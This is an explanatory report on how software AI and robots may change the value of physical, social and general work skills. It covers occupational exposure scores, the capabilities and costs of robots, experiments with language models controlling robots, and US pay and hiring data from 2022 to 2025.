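The scores only partly predict how AI use differs between occupations. Felten's score accounts for 53 per cent of the variation in use, the most generous version of Eloundou's for 50 per cent, Webb's for 23 per cent, and a 2018 score for machine learning for less than 1 per cent. The scores are much worse at predicting which individuals use AI. Even a worker's exact occupation explains less than 20 per cent of the variation in who uses it.

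Eloundou's score was furthest off for receptionists, implying that 54 per cent of them would use AI when only 8 per cent did. Bank tellers and medical secretaries also used it far less than predicted, which Bick and colleagues attribute to rules on confidential data, standardised procedures and perhaps weaker computer skills. By contrast, 61 per cent of construction equipment operators used AI, when the score implied 20 per cent. The comparison included occupations with at least 20 respondents, so the figure for any one occupation may be unreliable. But software AI can clearly reach manual workers through their planning, paperwork and fault-finding.

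Eloundou's scores can also be checked against records of chatbot conversations. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.64 between the scores and the use that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, observed across 756 occupations. Bick and colleagues warn that those who classify such conversations usually cannot see the user's occupation. In OpenAI's data, more than 15 per cent of chats count as editing documents, although only 2.4 per cent of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that task. A builder who uses a chatbot to polish a price quote may therefore be counted as an editor.

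The use of AI for a task does not show whether AI does it well. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 language models on realistic examples of more than 6,000 text-based tasks. People with experience of the job graded the answers from 1 to 9, and 60 per cent scored at least 7, meaning that a manager would accept them without edits. For the best models, the success rate on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60 per cent in mid-2024 to over 70 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, and models have improved since.

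The models did better on the written tasks of manual trades than on those of lawyers. Workers accepted 69 per cent of answers in installation and repair and 68 per cent in construction, but only 50 per cent in law. Mertens and colleagues tested only tasks on which a language model might save at least 10 per cent of the time. That excluded most construction tasks, so the higher acceptance rate does not make construction more exposed than law.

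To allow for this, Sartor and colleagues multiplied the share of tasks that passed this filter by the share of acceptable answers. In law, 85 per cent of tasks passed and half the answers were acceptable, so language models could complete about 42 per cent of all legal tasks. They could complete 52 per cent of tasks in computer and mathematical jobs and 12 per cent in construction. The job families rank in a similar order on Felten's score, with a correlation of 0.91. The main divide between desk and manual work therefore remains when people judge real output.

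The test gave the models all the information they needed, which an employer would have to gather and supply. Like the surveys of use, it was limited to software. No comparable test covers robots across the economy, so the robot half of the comparison depends much more on judgement.

### Why a score does not forecast pay

An exposure score doesn't measure whether the technology helps or replaces the worker. Eloundou and colleagues chose not to distinguish the two, and Sartor and colleagues don't either. The warehouse robot could raise or lower demand for packers, depending on how customers responded to lower prices, but the packers' exposure score would be the same either way.

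The measure by Sartor and colleagues also leaves out cost. They cite research by Svanberg and colleagues on computer vision, which found that automation would save firms money on only a minority of the visual tasks the technology could do. With robots, firms also have to pay for the machine, its installation and its upkeep. Sartor and colleagues therefore describe their measure as an upper bound on where physical automation could affect work. Dentists score high on it but near zero on an index by Anthropic researchers that counts only robots demonstrated so far.

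The formula also adds up capabilities as if each were useful alone. To repair a pipe under a sink, a robot has to reach it, see it, grip it and work out what is wrong. A robot that can do only three of these cannot finish the job, but the plumber's score would already be most of the way to its maximum. Sartor and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Removing the four capabilities that involve handling objects shifted the average occupation 11.6 percentile points in the ranking, compared with 3.8 points for removing the two that involve moving around. By this measure, robots that handle objects well would reach more work than robots that move around well, but the exercise does not show how close robots are to handling objects well.

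Scores are also more reliable for ranking than for absolute levels. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) tested 33 set-ups in which a language model graded AI answers to work tasks. Most were reasonably good at picking the better of two answers, but the share of answers they judged acceptable ranged from 3 to 98 per cent. Workers in the relevant occupations judged 61 per cent acceptable. When Sartor and colleagues asked seven people to rate 50 of their pairs, the people ranked them similarly to the model (a correlation of 0.76) but rated 82 per cent of them higher than the model did.

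The most serious gap for judging the relative value of physical skill is that the robot and software AI scores can't be compared with each other. Both scores in the job-family table are set to average zero, so they would look the same if every robot became twice as capable. Construction's 1.12 for robots and computing's 1.45 for software AI show where each technology would reach first, but not whether robots would lower builders' pay by more than software lowers programmers' pay.

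## Robots in use: what they can do, where, and at what cost

An exposure score takes no account of what a robot costs or where it can work. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), published on 30 September, adds both to an index of about 900 US occupations and 19,000 tasks. The researchers gave each physical task one of four ratings, according to the most demanding setting in which an existing robot can do it:

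- a setting that keeps changing, such as a city street
- an orderly setting that robots share with people, such as a warehouse
- a setting built around the robot, such as an assembly line
- none of these

Physical tasks take up 46 per cent of American working hours. Robots of one kind or another can do 74 per cent of that work, or 34 per cent of all hours, mostly in more controlled settings. But they cost less than people for only 0.3 per cent of all hours, which is less than 1 per cent of the hours they could work.

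The 0.3 per cent is low partly because the index weights tasks by the hours people work now, so car-body welding that factories automated decades ago hardly counts. The figure describes the next round of automation and is a poor measure of how much work robots have already replaced.

All these numbers are estimates, as Nakamura (2026) points out in *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか*, an article on the study. Anthropic's own model, Claude, analysed the tasks, the time they take, the robots' abilities and the costs, and sometimes judged an ability from examples of similar work. Lyu and Thompson found that language models rank work more reliably than they score it, so the ranking of jobs is probably more reliable than the 74 per cent figure.

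Together, robots and language models could do, or help with, tasks that fill about 80 per cent of working time. The rest is either highly interpersonal or requires physical skills that robots lack. Some physical skills are therefore protected from automation along with social skills, while many general skills are not.

### Packing compared with welding

Anthropic estimated the annual cost of robots doing as much work as one person, including purchase, installation, maintenance, electricity and human supervision. According to Choi (2026), in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*, packing is one of the few jobs in which robots compete on cost, and they can do 97 per cent of its tasks. Robots can weld too, but automating a welder's whole job would cost about five times as much as employing the welder.

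Most of the extra cost comes from the welder's other tasks, such as moving large parts into line, climbing ladders and checking the finished seam, because each needs another machine. The budget below is invented to show how the costs could add up, and only the fivefold ratio for welding comes from the study.

| Yearly cost | Packing | Welding |
|---|---|---|
| Main machine, spread over its working life | $15,000 | $25,000 |
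| Machines for the rest of the job | $0 | $180,000 |
| Maintenance and electricity | $8,000 | $45,000 |
| Human supervision | $12,000 | $50,000 |
| *Total for the robots* | *$35,000* | *$300,000* |
| *Employee doing the same work* | *$40,000* | *$60,000* |

A machine that climbs ladders costs nearly as much to own whether it makes four trips a day or four hundred. A welder might climb a ladder four times a day, so automating those climbs would be expensive per trip. Packing is repetitive enough to keep one machine busy, which spreads the cost over many more uses.

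The fivefold figure applies to replacing the whole job. A workshop could instead buy only the welding arm and keep a person to position the parts and inspect the seams. This would cost much less and would lower the price of welding skill without eliminating the job. The 0.3 per cent may therefore understate the pressure on a particular skill within a job that robots cannot profitably take over.

### How quickly the cost would have to fall

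Robot prices have fallen by about 3 per cent a year. At that rate, Anthropic estimates, robots will take 40 years to become the cheaper option for 10 per cent of work. Choi adds that a 20 per cent price cut would raise that share only from 0.3 to 0.8 per cent of hours.

After 40 years of 3 per cent falls, the price is 0.97^40, or about 30 per cent of today's. The projection therefore amounts to saying that a 70 per cent fall would make robots competitive for a tenth of work, and the waiting time depends on the yearly rate:

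years = ln(0.30) ÷ ln(1 − yearly fall)

The table repeats the calculation for faster falls in cost. Its last column applies the same method to the welder's job, where the cost has to fall by 80 per cent.

| Yearly fall in cost | Years until robots are cheaper for 10% of work | Years until robots match the welder's cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 40 | 53 |
| 5% | 24 | 31 |
| 10% | 12 | 15 |
| 20% | 5 | 7 |

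Mass production or better software could plausibly bring a rate of 10 per cent a year, which would shorten the 40 years to 12. The 40-year figure assumes the past trend continues, so a young person choosing a trade should not treat it as a forecast.

However, a faster fall in the machine's price would not be enough. If the machine makes up 40 per cent of the total cost and gets 20 per cent cheaper each year, while installation, maintenance and supervision get only 3 per cent cheaper, the total takes about 23 years to fall by 70 per cent.

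Nakamura notes that the calculations hold wages and the content of jobs fixed. If wages rose by 1.5 per cent a year relative to other prices, the 40-year estimate would fall to about 27 years. Wages in physical jobs could also fall, for instance if software AI pushed office workers into them. That would delay automation, because robots would take longer to become the cheaper option.

### What robots do reliably

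*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, is the best survey of autonomous robots. It assesses 14 tasks on reliability, speed, cost and "transfer", its term for whether a robot can cope with new objects and places. It excludes most industrial robots because they follow a program or a remote operator.

Robots do only four of the 14 tasks commercially. Three mainly involve moving around: delivering food, carrying people through large buildings, and inspecting things underwater. The fourth is picking items in warehouses.

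Warehouse robots are the most relevant to the market value of physical strength. Amazon has more than a million robotic units, though most have little autonomy. Its Vulcan arm takes items from shelves and stows them in compartments at close to human speed, and can handle both books and bags of sweets. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse robots of this kind succeed more than 99 per cent of the time.

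Both machines depend on people and on a suitable layout. Vulcan works in an area closed to staff and needs human help with awkward items, while an employee has to bring Stretch to each container. Stretch costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000. Spread over eight years, that is $37,500 to $62,500 a year before maintenance, or about one worker's pay. It makes financial sense only if it does more work than one person, for example by running several shifts.

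Driverless vehicles have also moved beyond trials. Self-driving cars are spreading, and Caterpillar and Komatsu have put thousands of autonomous trucks to work in remote mines with little human oversight. Delivery robots and drones are at an earlier stage. Uber Eats has used wheeled robots in parts of Japan for nearly two years, Just Eat uses four-legged ones in Britain, and the drone companies Wing and Zipline serve a few American towns and cities. These services all cover small areas. The wheeled robots move at about 7 km/h and occasionally get stuck in the middle of the road.

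Inspection robots have the clearest cost advantage because they work in places that are difficult or dangerous for people to enter. Advanced Navigation's Hydrus, a small submarine that films pipes and cables, costs $45,000, compared with over $1 million for rival machines. The company reports savings of up to 75 per cent on some tasks. Batteries limit all these machines. The best four-legged robots, like most flying and underwater drones, last about two hours.

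### Why homes and building sites are harder

Robots need less precision to move around than to handle objects. A robot crossing a room can be 10 centimetres off course without harm, but one reaching for a glass will miss it if its hand is 10 centimetres off. Practice in simulation also helps less with gripping, because simulations reproduce contact forces less accurately than movement.

What a robot can do depends as much on where it works as on the task. Warehouse operators can arrange shelves to suit the robot and keep them that way. In a home, people move the furniture, the dishes vary, and the dishwasher may be nearly empty or nearly full. Rivière and Denain found robots that load plates and bowls but not small cutlery, and others that wipe counters, but none that can clean a whole kitchen. Work on a building site changes the site every day, so construction robots do single steps, such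 as demolition, bricklaying or surveying.

So far, robots have done only part of the work of assembling furniture or cooking a meal. In the demonstration that came closest to full furniture assembly, a robot at Berkeley lifted planks and held them in position, and a person drove all the screws. The last plank had special handles so that the robot could grip it. In restaurant kitchens, a robot called Zippy grills meat after people have peeled and cut the ingredients, but no robot has made an ordinary pasta dish or salad from start to finish.

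Small error rates also matter more in long jobs. A robot that succeeds at each step 95 per cent of the time completes a ten-step job only about 60 per cent of the time (0.95^10). To complete the job 99 per cent of the time, it must succeed at each step 99.9 per cent of the time. Warehouse picking is a short task, so a person can quickly fix an occasional failure, but a failure late in a plumbing repair can flood the kitchen.

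Price is less of an obstacle in homes. Rivière and Denain put the average American cleaning visit at $175, so weekly visits cost about $9,100 a year. 1X's humanoid robot Neo rents for $500 a month, or $6,000 a year. A robot that could clean a house properly at that price would already undercut the cleaner. The cleaner's job is safe for now because no robot can do it, so only better robots would threaten it, whereas a drop in price would be enough to threaten the welder's.

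### From programmed movements to learned ones

A programmed factory robot repeats fixed movements and can ruin a weld if the car frame is slightly out of position. Each new task requires another engineering project, so factories automate only work that repeats for long enough to repay the cost.

Learned control starts from examples. A person does the task hundreds of times by operating the robot remotely, and a neural network learns to predict the right movement from the camera images. Many recent systems are *vision-language-action models*, which take in images and a written instruction and produce movements. Developers first train one model on a broad collection of data, sometimes from many kinds of robot, and then adjust it with a smaller set of examples for each task. Language models are trained similarly, learning general patterns from huge amounts of text before any specialised training.

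In 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones, the Toyota Research Institute found that a broadly pretrained model matched or beat models trained for a single task on nearly every task. Such pretraining makes it cheaper to add a task. The American company Physical Intelligence collected under nine hours of examples for most of the tasks in one set of household challenges, including opening a lock with a key.

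The roboticist who devised those challenges had expected some of them to require a sense of touch. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he says he greatly underestimated what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. Physical Intelligence's robots inserted keys and spread peanut butter by sight alone.

The table gives results from Rivière and Denain's review. Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory, Figure makes humanoid robots, and Dyna Robotics supplies towel-folding robots to commercial laundries.

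| Task | Developer | Success rate | Speed compared with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding napkins for 24 hours | Dyna Robotics | 99.4% | About 60% |
| Sorting parcels for an hour | Figure | 95% | About 25% |
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | Physical Intelligence | 95% | About 20% on simple items |
| Folding harder items, such as jeans | Physical Intelligence | 75% | 10% or less for jeans |
| Lacing a shoe, easy and messy versions | Google DeepMind | 70% and 40% | About 25% |
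| Household challenges, average | Physical Intelligence | 52% | About 20% for the key |

Speed matters less than the last column suggests, because robots can work longer hours than people. In a 20-hour day, a robot working at a quarter of human speed does as much as a person does in five hours, and one working at 60 per cent does as much as a person does in twelve. Reliability matters more, because someone who has to watch a robot that fails half the time could usually do the task sooner themselves.

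The success rates are also weak evidence of how well robots handle unfamiliar objects and places, which matter most for non-routine work. Physical Intelligence has the best evidence on this. One of its models folded 50 new items in a home it had not trained in. Another, trained on data from about 104 homes, tidied bedrooms in new homes nearly as well as a model trained in those homes, though it often failed on the first try. For most of the other household tasks, nobody has shown that the skill carries over to new objects or places.

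Overall success rates vary with the choice of tasks. Stanford University's AI Index found that robots fail at about 88 per cent of household tasks, according to Ticong (2026), *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*. That is hard to reconcile with the 95 per cent success rate for T-shirts unless the tasks are very different. Common tests would help, but *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* explains that they are rare because each trial needs a real robot or a large simulation, and someone has to put the real objects back afterwards. The article also describes gaming of RoboArena, a public ranking based on volunteers' comparisons. Some teams signed up as judges but often left their assigned evaluations unfinished.

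### Language models at the controls

Some researchers expect software AI to speed up robotics so much that past prices and progress will be poor guides. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an essay series, argues this about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do intellectual work as well as people can. It argues that once engineers know which machines to build, industry could produce them at scale within a few years, and that an AI able to do any remote job could probably operate a robot too. The argument depends mainly on whether skill at reasoning carries over to controlling a body.

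In August 2025, Anthropic recruited eight of its staff, none with much experience of robots, and randomly split them into two teams of four. Each team had to get a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball, and only one team could use Claude. In a follow-up, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), the newer Claude Opus 4.7 did the programming without human help, apart from a researcher who plugged in the laptop and approved its commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, the team without Claude took 361 minutes, the team with Claude took 181, and Opus 4.7 took under 10.

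The model failed at the fetching itself. It moved the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but with too little control to get it there. The volunteers' own programs had failed at the same stage, although people steering by hand had learned to nudge the ball back. A researcher with more robotics experience managed to write a program that fetched the ball.

This progress could lower the cost of robots even if the machines stay the same. Two-thirds of a robot's cost goes to specialists. If software halved that amount, the total would fall by a third, as much as it would after 13 years of 3 per cent annual price falls. But connecting to a robot dog's camera is far simpler than fitting out a production line, so the saving in a factory could be much smaller. Part of the saving would also be income lost by robot technicians.

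The other experiments tested physical control more directly. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave several language models control of simulated robots and one real one. When a model dictated each movement of a simulated arm, it completed between 0 and 5.5 per cent of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. Models did far better when they supervised a vision-language-action model, which controlled the movements. Even with the best supervisors, the pair did slightly worse than the vision-language-action model alone, except on tasks that model could not do, where the strongest language models helped.

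None of the models got a humanoid robot to stand up from the floor, even when they could write or train a controller for it. Balancing in real time would take about 83 commands a second, and language models that skip the reasoning step take 2.5 to 5 seconds for each one, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. Berman and colleagues therefore paused the simulation between commands. But the results improved with most new generations of model, and stronger models have come out since.

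So far, general reasoning has carried over to planning and programming much better than to handling objects. Language models could still drive rapid automation by designing and training robot controllers instead of moving each joint themselves. But the failure with the humanoid shows that, in mid-2026, they could not yet do this for the hardest machine.

### Fifty years of pay in exposed jobs

Anthropic also compared its scores with changes in pay and employment over the past 50 years. Both fell further in jobs more exposed to robots. Workers in these jobs are more likely to be men, to have less education and to earn less.

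This fits the first part of the forecast, that physical work loses value relative to other work, but it is weaker evidence that robots were the cause. Driving is among the most exposed occupations, but robots have only recently begun to drive on public roads, so they cannot explain drivers' pay in the 1980s or 1990s. Imports and composition effects could also explain part of the pattern. The Dutch and American studies of robot adoption deal with these other explanations much better.

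Each year, on average, robots became able to do about 2 per cent of the physical work that they previously could not do. About 26 per cent of physical work is now out of their reach. At the same pace, that share would fall to 21 per cent in ten years (26 × 0.98^10) and take 34 years to halve. Learned control could speed this up, since it is designed for the varied work that programmed robots could not do.

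### Which physical skills are under pressure

Driving, carrying and packing face the most pressure from automation. Robots already do all three commercially, and warehouse and driving jobs score high on Anthropic's index. These jobs mostly depend on strength, stamina and alertness, which many people have and which take little training. The wider industry is also automating low-skill work first. SemiAnalysis' *Robotics Levels of Autonomy*, which ranks robots by how independently and dexterously they work, describes general-purpose robots as in early pilots for low-skill jobs.

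Robots can lower the value of manual dexterity in factories, where the work stays in one place, while it keeps its value in houses. The Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoid robots to plug connectors into battery packs at human speed, with 99 per cent reliability, even though the cables bend and sag. Yet no robot has attempted to connect the cables inside an ordinary desktop computer, where space is tight and the view is poor. An electrician working inside an old wall faces conditions more like those inside the computer than those on the battery line.

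Repair and nursing are among the least exposed jobs, because today's robots can do little of the work even in highly controlled settings. Sartor and colleagues score installation and repair well above average for exposure, but Anthropic's index is the better guide to the next few years because it counts only tasks that robots have been shown to do.

Hospital porters who move people and supplies are more exposed to automation than the nurses they work with. Autonomous machines already travel between floors in hospitals, and self-driving wheelchairs take passengers around Narita Airport in Japan. Cleaning is also partly exposed. Loki Robotics ran cleaning robots on campuses and in offices for more than six months, but a person had to take over remotely in many unusual situations. The remote operator still uses judgement and hand–eye coordination, but does not need a cleaner's strength or stamina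 and can live in another city.

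## Pay and hiring since 2022: what the labour market shows so far

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so the American wage survey of May 2022 shows pay just before software AI came into general use. The latest survey covers May 2025. Robots that cost less than human workers were still rare in those three years, so any effect of AI on the relative value of physical skills should have come mainly through its effect on desk work.

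The 2022 and 2025 figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2023 and 2026 respectively). The consumer price index rose from 292.3 in May 2022 to 321.5 in May 2025 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2025), so pay had to rise by 10 per cent to keep its buying power. "Real" changes are those left after subtracting this 10 per cent.

| Occupation | Mean annual pay, 2022 | Mean annual pay, 2025 | Real change, mean | Real change, median | Change in jobs |
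|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home health and personal care aides | $30,930 | $36,120 | +6.2% | +7.8% | +22.9% |
| Registered nurses | $89,010 | $101,420 | +3.6% | +9.2% | +10.0% |
| Customer service representatives | $41,190 | $46,590 | +2.8% | +7.8% | −9.9% |
| Bookkeeping clerks | $47,440 | $53,560 | +2.7% | +0.5% | −11.4% |
| General office clerks | $41,140 | $46,420 | +2.6% | +7.6% | −2.1% |
| Warehouse labourers and freight movers | $37,510 | $42,260 | +2.4% | +1.3% | +0.6% |
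| Heavy truck drivers | $53,090 | $59,710 | +2.3% | +6.8% | +3.9% |
| Construction labourers | $46,350 | $52,030 | +2.1% | +5.2% | +8.3% |
| Software developers | $132,930 | $148,100 | +1.3% | −2.8% | +10.0% |
| Plumbers and pipefitters | $65,190 | $72,170 | +0.7% | −3.5% | +8.9% |
| General and operations managers | $122,860 | $134,940 | −0.1% | −2.0% | +3.7% |
| Electricians | $65,280 | $71,490 | −0.4% | −4.6% | +9.7% |
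| Elementary school teachers | $68,000 | $72,650 | −2.9% | n/a | −0.4% |
| Computer programmers | $102,790 | $105,170 | −7.0% | −6.7% | −30.5% |
| *All occupations* | *$61,900* | *$69,770* | *+2.5%* | *+0.1%* | *+5.1%* |

The mean and median differ by several points in some rows. For many private employers, the survey records only how many workers fall into each of 12 pay bands, which makes the median hard to estimate. Differences of a point or two therefore mean little. But care aides and nurses do well on both measures, while electricians, managers and programmers do badly on both.

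### Which skills gained

The pay rises of care aides and nurses, who have the most social jobs in the table apart from teachers, are weak evidence that social skill gained value. Cashiers' real pay also rose, by 5.0 per cent, while their number fell by 6 per cent, and hardly anyone would put that down to a new premium on cashiers' skills. Both cashiers and care aides earned less than $15 an hour in 2022, so a shortage of low-paid workers or higher minimum wages could have raised the pay of both. Teachers' real pay fell, but that is also weak evidence about social skill, because the probable cause is that public budgets lagged behind inflation.

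Whole occupational groups show the same tilt towards the low-paid.

| Occupational group | Mean pay, 2022 | Real change in mean pay | Change in jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare support | $35,560 | +4.3% | +16.3% |
| Transport and material moving | $43,930 | +3.2% | +0.9% |
| Office and administrative support | $45,550 | +2.9% | −4.9% |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | $55,680 | +3.4% | +4.5% |
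| Construction and extraction | $58,400 | +1.8% | +5.8% |
| Education and library | $63,240 | −2.9% | +7.1% |
| Business and finance | $86,080 | +0.6% | +8.9% |
| Healthcare practitioners | $96,770 | +2.1% | +8.6% |
| Computer and mathematical | $108,130 | +1.0% | +5.1% |
| Management | $131,200 | +0.7% | +12.9% |

Pay in repair, transport and construction rose faster than pay in computing, finance and management. Physical skill appears to have gained value relative to general skill, the opposite of the forecast. But the physical groups also started from lower pay, which could explain their faster growth. It is hard to separate the two explanations without comparing jobs that paid about the same in 2022.

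Transport workers and office staff are one such pair. Their real pay rose by 3.2 and 2.9 per cent respectively, a difference too small to interpret. Plumbers and paralegals are another. Paralegals earned $62,840 in 2022, close to a plumber's pay, and their job consists largely of the reading and drafting that language models do well. Real mean pay rose by 0.9 per cent for paralegals and 0.7 per cent for plumbers, while real median pay fell by 3.4 and 3.5 per cent respectively. The number of jobs grew by 14 per cent for paralegals and 9 per cent for plumbers. These comparisons suggest that low pay explains much of the apparent gain for physical work, although two pairs are limited evidence.

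### Fewer clerks, higher average pay

Clerks' pay rose slightly faster than the average, even though software AI should have lowered pay in clerical work first. Their numbers fell, with 284,000 fewer customer service representatives and 177,000 fewer bookkeeping clerks in 2025 than in 2022.

A composition effect could explain this. An office might have 88 experienced clerks on $23 an hour and 12 beginners on $18. If four beginners leave and the office does not replace them, its average wage goes up by 0.8 per cent, although nobody has had a rise. The precedent is the factory operators studied by Roys and Taber, whose numbers halved while the pay of those who remained held up fairly well.

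Another problem is that employers choose the job titles. Over three years, the United States lost 30 per cent of its computer programmers and gained 153,000 software developers. Part of that loss may be programmers whom firms retitled as developers. For programmers, developers, testers and web designers together, jobs rose by 4.9 per cent and real mean pay by 1.8 per cent, which is slightly below the average for all occupations.

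Among physical jobs, the most suggestive change is in packing, one of the few kinds of work in which robots already compete on cost. The number of people who pack by hand fell by 94,000, or 14 per cent, while the number who run packaging and filling machines rose by nearly 10,000. Hand packers' real pay rose by 2.5 per cent, in line with the average. Machines may have taken over some of the work, but online shopping was also unusually high in 2022, and its return to normal would have cut packing jobs even without robots. If robots caused the job losses, they have not so far lowered the pay of the remaining hand packers.

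### Occupations more and less exposed to software AI

Economists can better estimate the effect of AI by comparing occupations by how much of their work it affects. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic did this in March 2026 with a measure called observed exposure. It starts from Eloundou's ratings of which tasks a language model could speed up, then counts only those for which people use Claude often enough at work. Tasks that Claude does on its own get full weight, and tasks in which it assists a person get half.

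Observed exposure is the share of working time spent on tasks that firms have automated with Claude, plus half the share spent on tasks that people do with its help. Tasks that rarely appear in the records count as zero. A clerk who spends 40 per cent of the week on automated tasks and 20 per cent on assisted ones therefore scores 50 per cent. Computer programmers score highest at 75 per cent, with customer service representatives second and data entry keyers at 67 per cent. In computing and mathematical jobs, language models could in theory speed up 94 per cent of tasks, but observed exposure was 33 per cent. The measure leaves out whatever people do with other companies' chatbots, so it probably understates use.

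About 30 per cent of workers score zero for exposure, among them cooks, dishwashers, bartenders and motorcycle mechanics. Comparing the most exposed quarter with this group is therefore close to comparing desk work with physical and in-person work. The most exposed quarter earned 47 per cent more just before ChatGPT appeared, and 17.4 per cent of them had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5 per cent of the unexposed.

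Anthropic used the Current Population Survey to track the gap in unemployment between the two groups. It tested whether the gap changed after ChatGPT's release, using a difference-in-differences design, which removes the influence of anything that affects both groups equally. The gap widened slightly, but the change was indistinguishable from zero.

The test could detect a change of about one percentage point in the unemployment rate of exposed workers. It would therefore reveal a doubling of that rate from 3 to 6 per cent, comparable to the doubling of national unemployment in the recession of 2007–2009. But exposed workers make up a quarter of the workforce, so one point is roughly 400,000 people, and a smaller loss of jobs could go unnoticed.

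Young workers are the exception to this overall stability. Using records from the payroll company ADP, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by 6 to 16 per cent. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the fall came mostly from slower hiring rather than job losses.

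Anthropic's own figures are weak evidence of the same pattern. Each month about 2 per cent of young workers start a job in an unexposed occupation, and that rate has been stable. Starting in 2024, the rate for the most exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, hiring of young workers into exposed jobs was 14 per cent lower than in 2022, a difference that is barely statistically significant. Hiring of workers over 25 did not fall.

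Unemployment among the young did not rise either, but the figures may leave out some who could not find an office job. The survey often records no occupation for people who have never worked, and others may have stayed where they were, taken other work or gone back to college. Interest rates also rose steeply from 2022, just after technology firms had hired heavily, so exposed occupations might have taken on fewer beginners even without language models. AI explains the age pattern somewhat better, because a chatbot can do the simple drafting and checking that firms used to give juniors, but any hiring freeze hurts beginners most.

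In Germany, factories that adopted robots mostly kept their existing workers but hired fewer young people. If software AI is now having the same effect in offices, it will be slow to show up in average pay. The value of general skill would have fallen for a 23-year-old graduate while a 45-year-old analyst's wages kept rising.

Few of these studies look at pay. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) compared jobs and wages across American occupations between 2019 and 2024. It scored occupations separately by how well Microsoft's Copilot assistant handled their tasks in real use and by Frey and Osborne's older probabilities of automation. Occupations that scored high for Copilot gained both jobs and pay. Occupations at high or moderate risk on Frey and Osborne's measure, which include much physical and clerical work, had weaker employment than the low-risk group, though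 wages rose in all three risk groups.

This is useful evidence against the idea that exposure to language models had already cut pay by 2024. It is weaker evidence on relative value, since wages can rise in every group while one falls behind. The starting year is also a problem because the pandemic closed restaurants, shops and factories, while most office workers stayed home and kept their salaries. Part of the weak employment in high-risk occupations could therefore be left over from 2020.

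### What job advertisements ask for

The skills listed in job advertisements show some of what employers want before it affects pay. Many consultants and researchers expect AI to take over analysis and leave collaboration and persuasion to people. If they are right, advertisements should mention social skills more often.

Gulati, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Adoption Alters the Demand for Cognitive and Social Skills*, found that they did not. The researchers collected almost 7 million job advertisements from 595 listed American firms, sorted into some 42,000 narrowly defined roles. They identified roles whose advertisements began to ask for generative AI, for example by naming ChatGPT or "prompt engineering", and compared how the skills in these roles changed after ChatGPT's launch with the change in roles that did not mention AI. Because they followed the same role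 in the same firm, a shift towards different kinds of job cannot explain the result.

Their measure is a share:

social-skill intensity = social skills listed ÷ all skills listed

In roles that adopted AI, social skills fell as a share of all listed skills by 0.11 percentage points relative to other roles. That is 3.4 per cent of the average share, so social skills make up only about one in thirty listed skills. The share of cognitive skills did not change detectably.

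The share of social skills in the advertisements fell because employers added finance, legal and human resources skills to roles outside those departments. The number of social skills did not fall. Adding one administrative skill, such as budgeting, to a list of 30 skills that includes one social skill lowers the social share from 3.33 to 3.23 per cent, which is almost exactly the size of the measured effect.

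Gulati and colleagues considered two reasons for the additions. Workers might need to deal more with the finance and legal departments, which would take more social skill, or AI might let them do the paperwork themselves, which would take less. Gulati and colleagues favour the second explanation because the additions were concentrated among people who do not manage others. For example, an engineer who drafts a contract with a chatbot no longer has to explain the deal to a paralegal. In Deming's model, social skill is valuable because it makes it easier for colleagues to trade tasks, and a tool that lets people keep more tasks to themselves reduces that benefit.

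The same study sets out two other ways AI could make social skill less important. It could take over conversations, as a chatbot does when it answers customers. Or it could help an awkward negotiator perform like a decent one, so that employers need to pay less for a good one. Both would reduce the return to social skill more than longer lists would, and counting words in advertisements can hardly detect the second.

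Research that expects social skill to gain often measures demand across the whole economy rather than within each job. Madgavkar and colleagues (2024), whom Gulati and colleagues cite, project that demand for social and emotional skills will rise by 11 to 14 per cent by 2030. Such a rise can come from a change in the mix of jobs. American employers added 1.1 million healthcare support workers between 2022 and 2025 and cut 0.9 million office and administrative staff. That shift raises the amount of social skill the economy uses even if the work within each job stays the same. Demand for social skill can therefore rise across the economy while falling as a share of each office role that adopts AI.

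The study counts each skill listed in a job advertisement equally, so "negotiation" and "payroll" have the same weight whatever employers pay for them. Recruiters who use chatbots may also use them to write advertisements, and a chatbot can easily list more requirements than the job has. If that happened more often in roles that adopted AI, part of the result would reflect a change in how advertisements are written. Those roles are mostly in offices, so the study provides little evidence about strength or craft.

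### The trades boom

Much recent commentary describes a "blue-collar boom" in which AI threatens graduates while electricians and plumbers prosper. Official figures up to May 2025 support the part about jobs. The number of electricians grew by 67,000, or about 10 per cent, twice the rate for all occupations. The numbers of plumbers and construction equipment operators also grew substantially.

The data do not support the claim about pay. Electricians' mean pay fell slightly behind prices and almost 3 per cent behind the average worker's. But real pay rose by 6 per cent for both elevator installers and aircraft mechanics, and by almost 10 per cent for solar panel installers. Carpenters' pay grew at the average rate. Drywall installers' real pay did not change, and about 9 per cent of their jobs disappeared.

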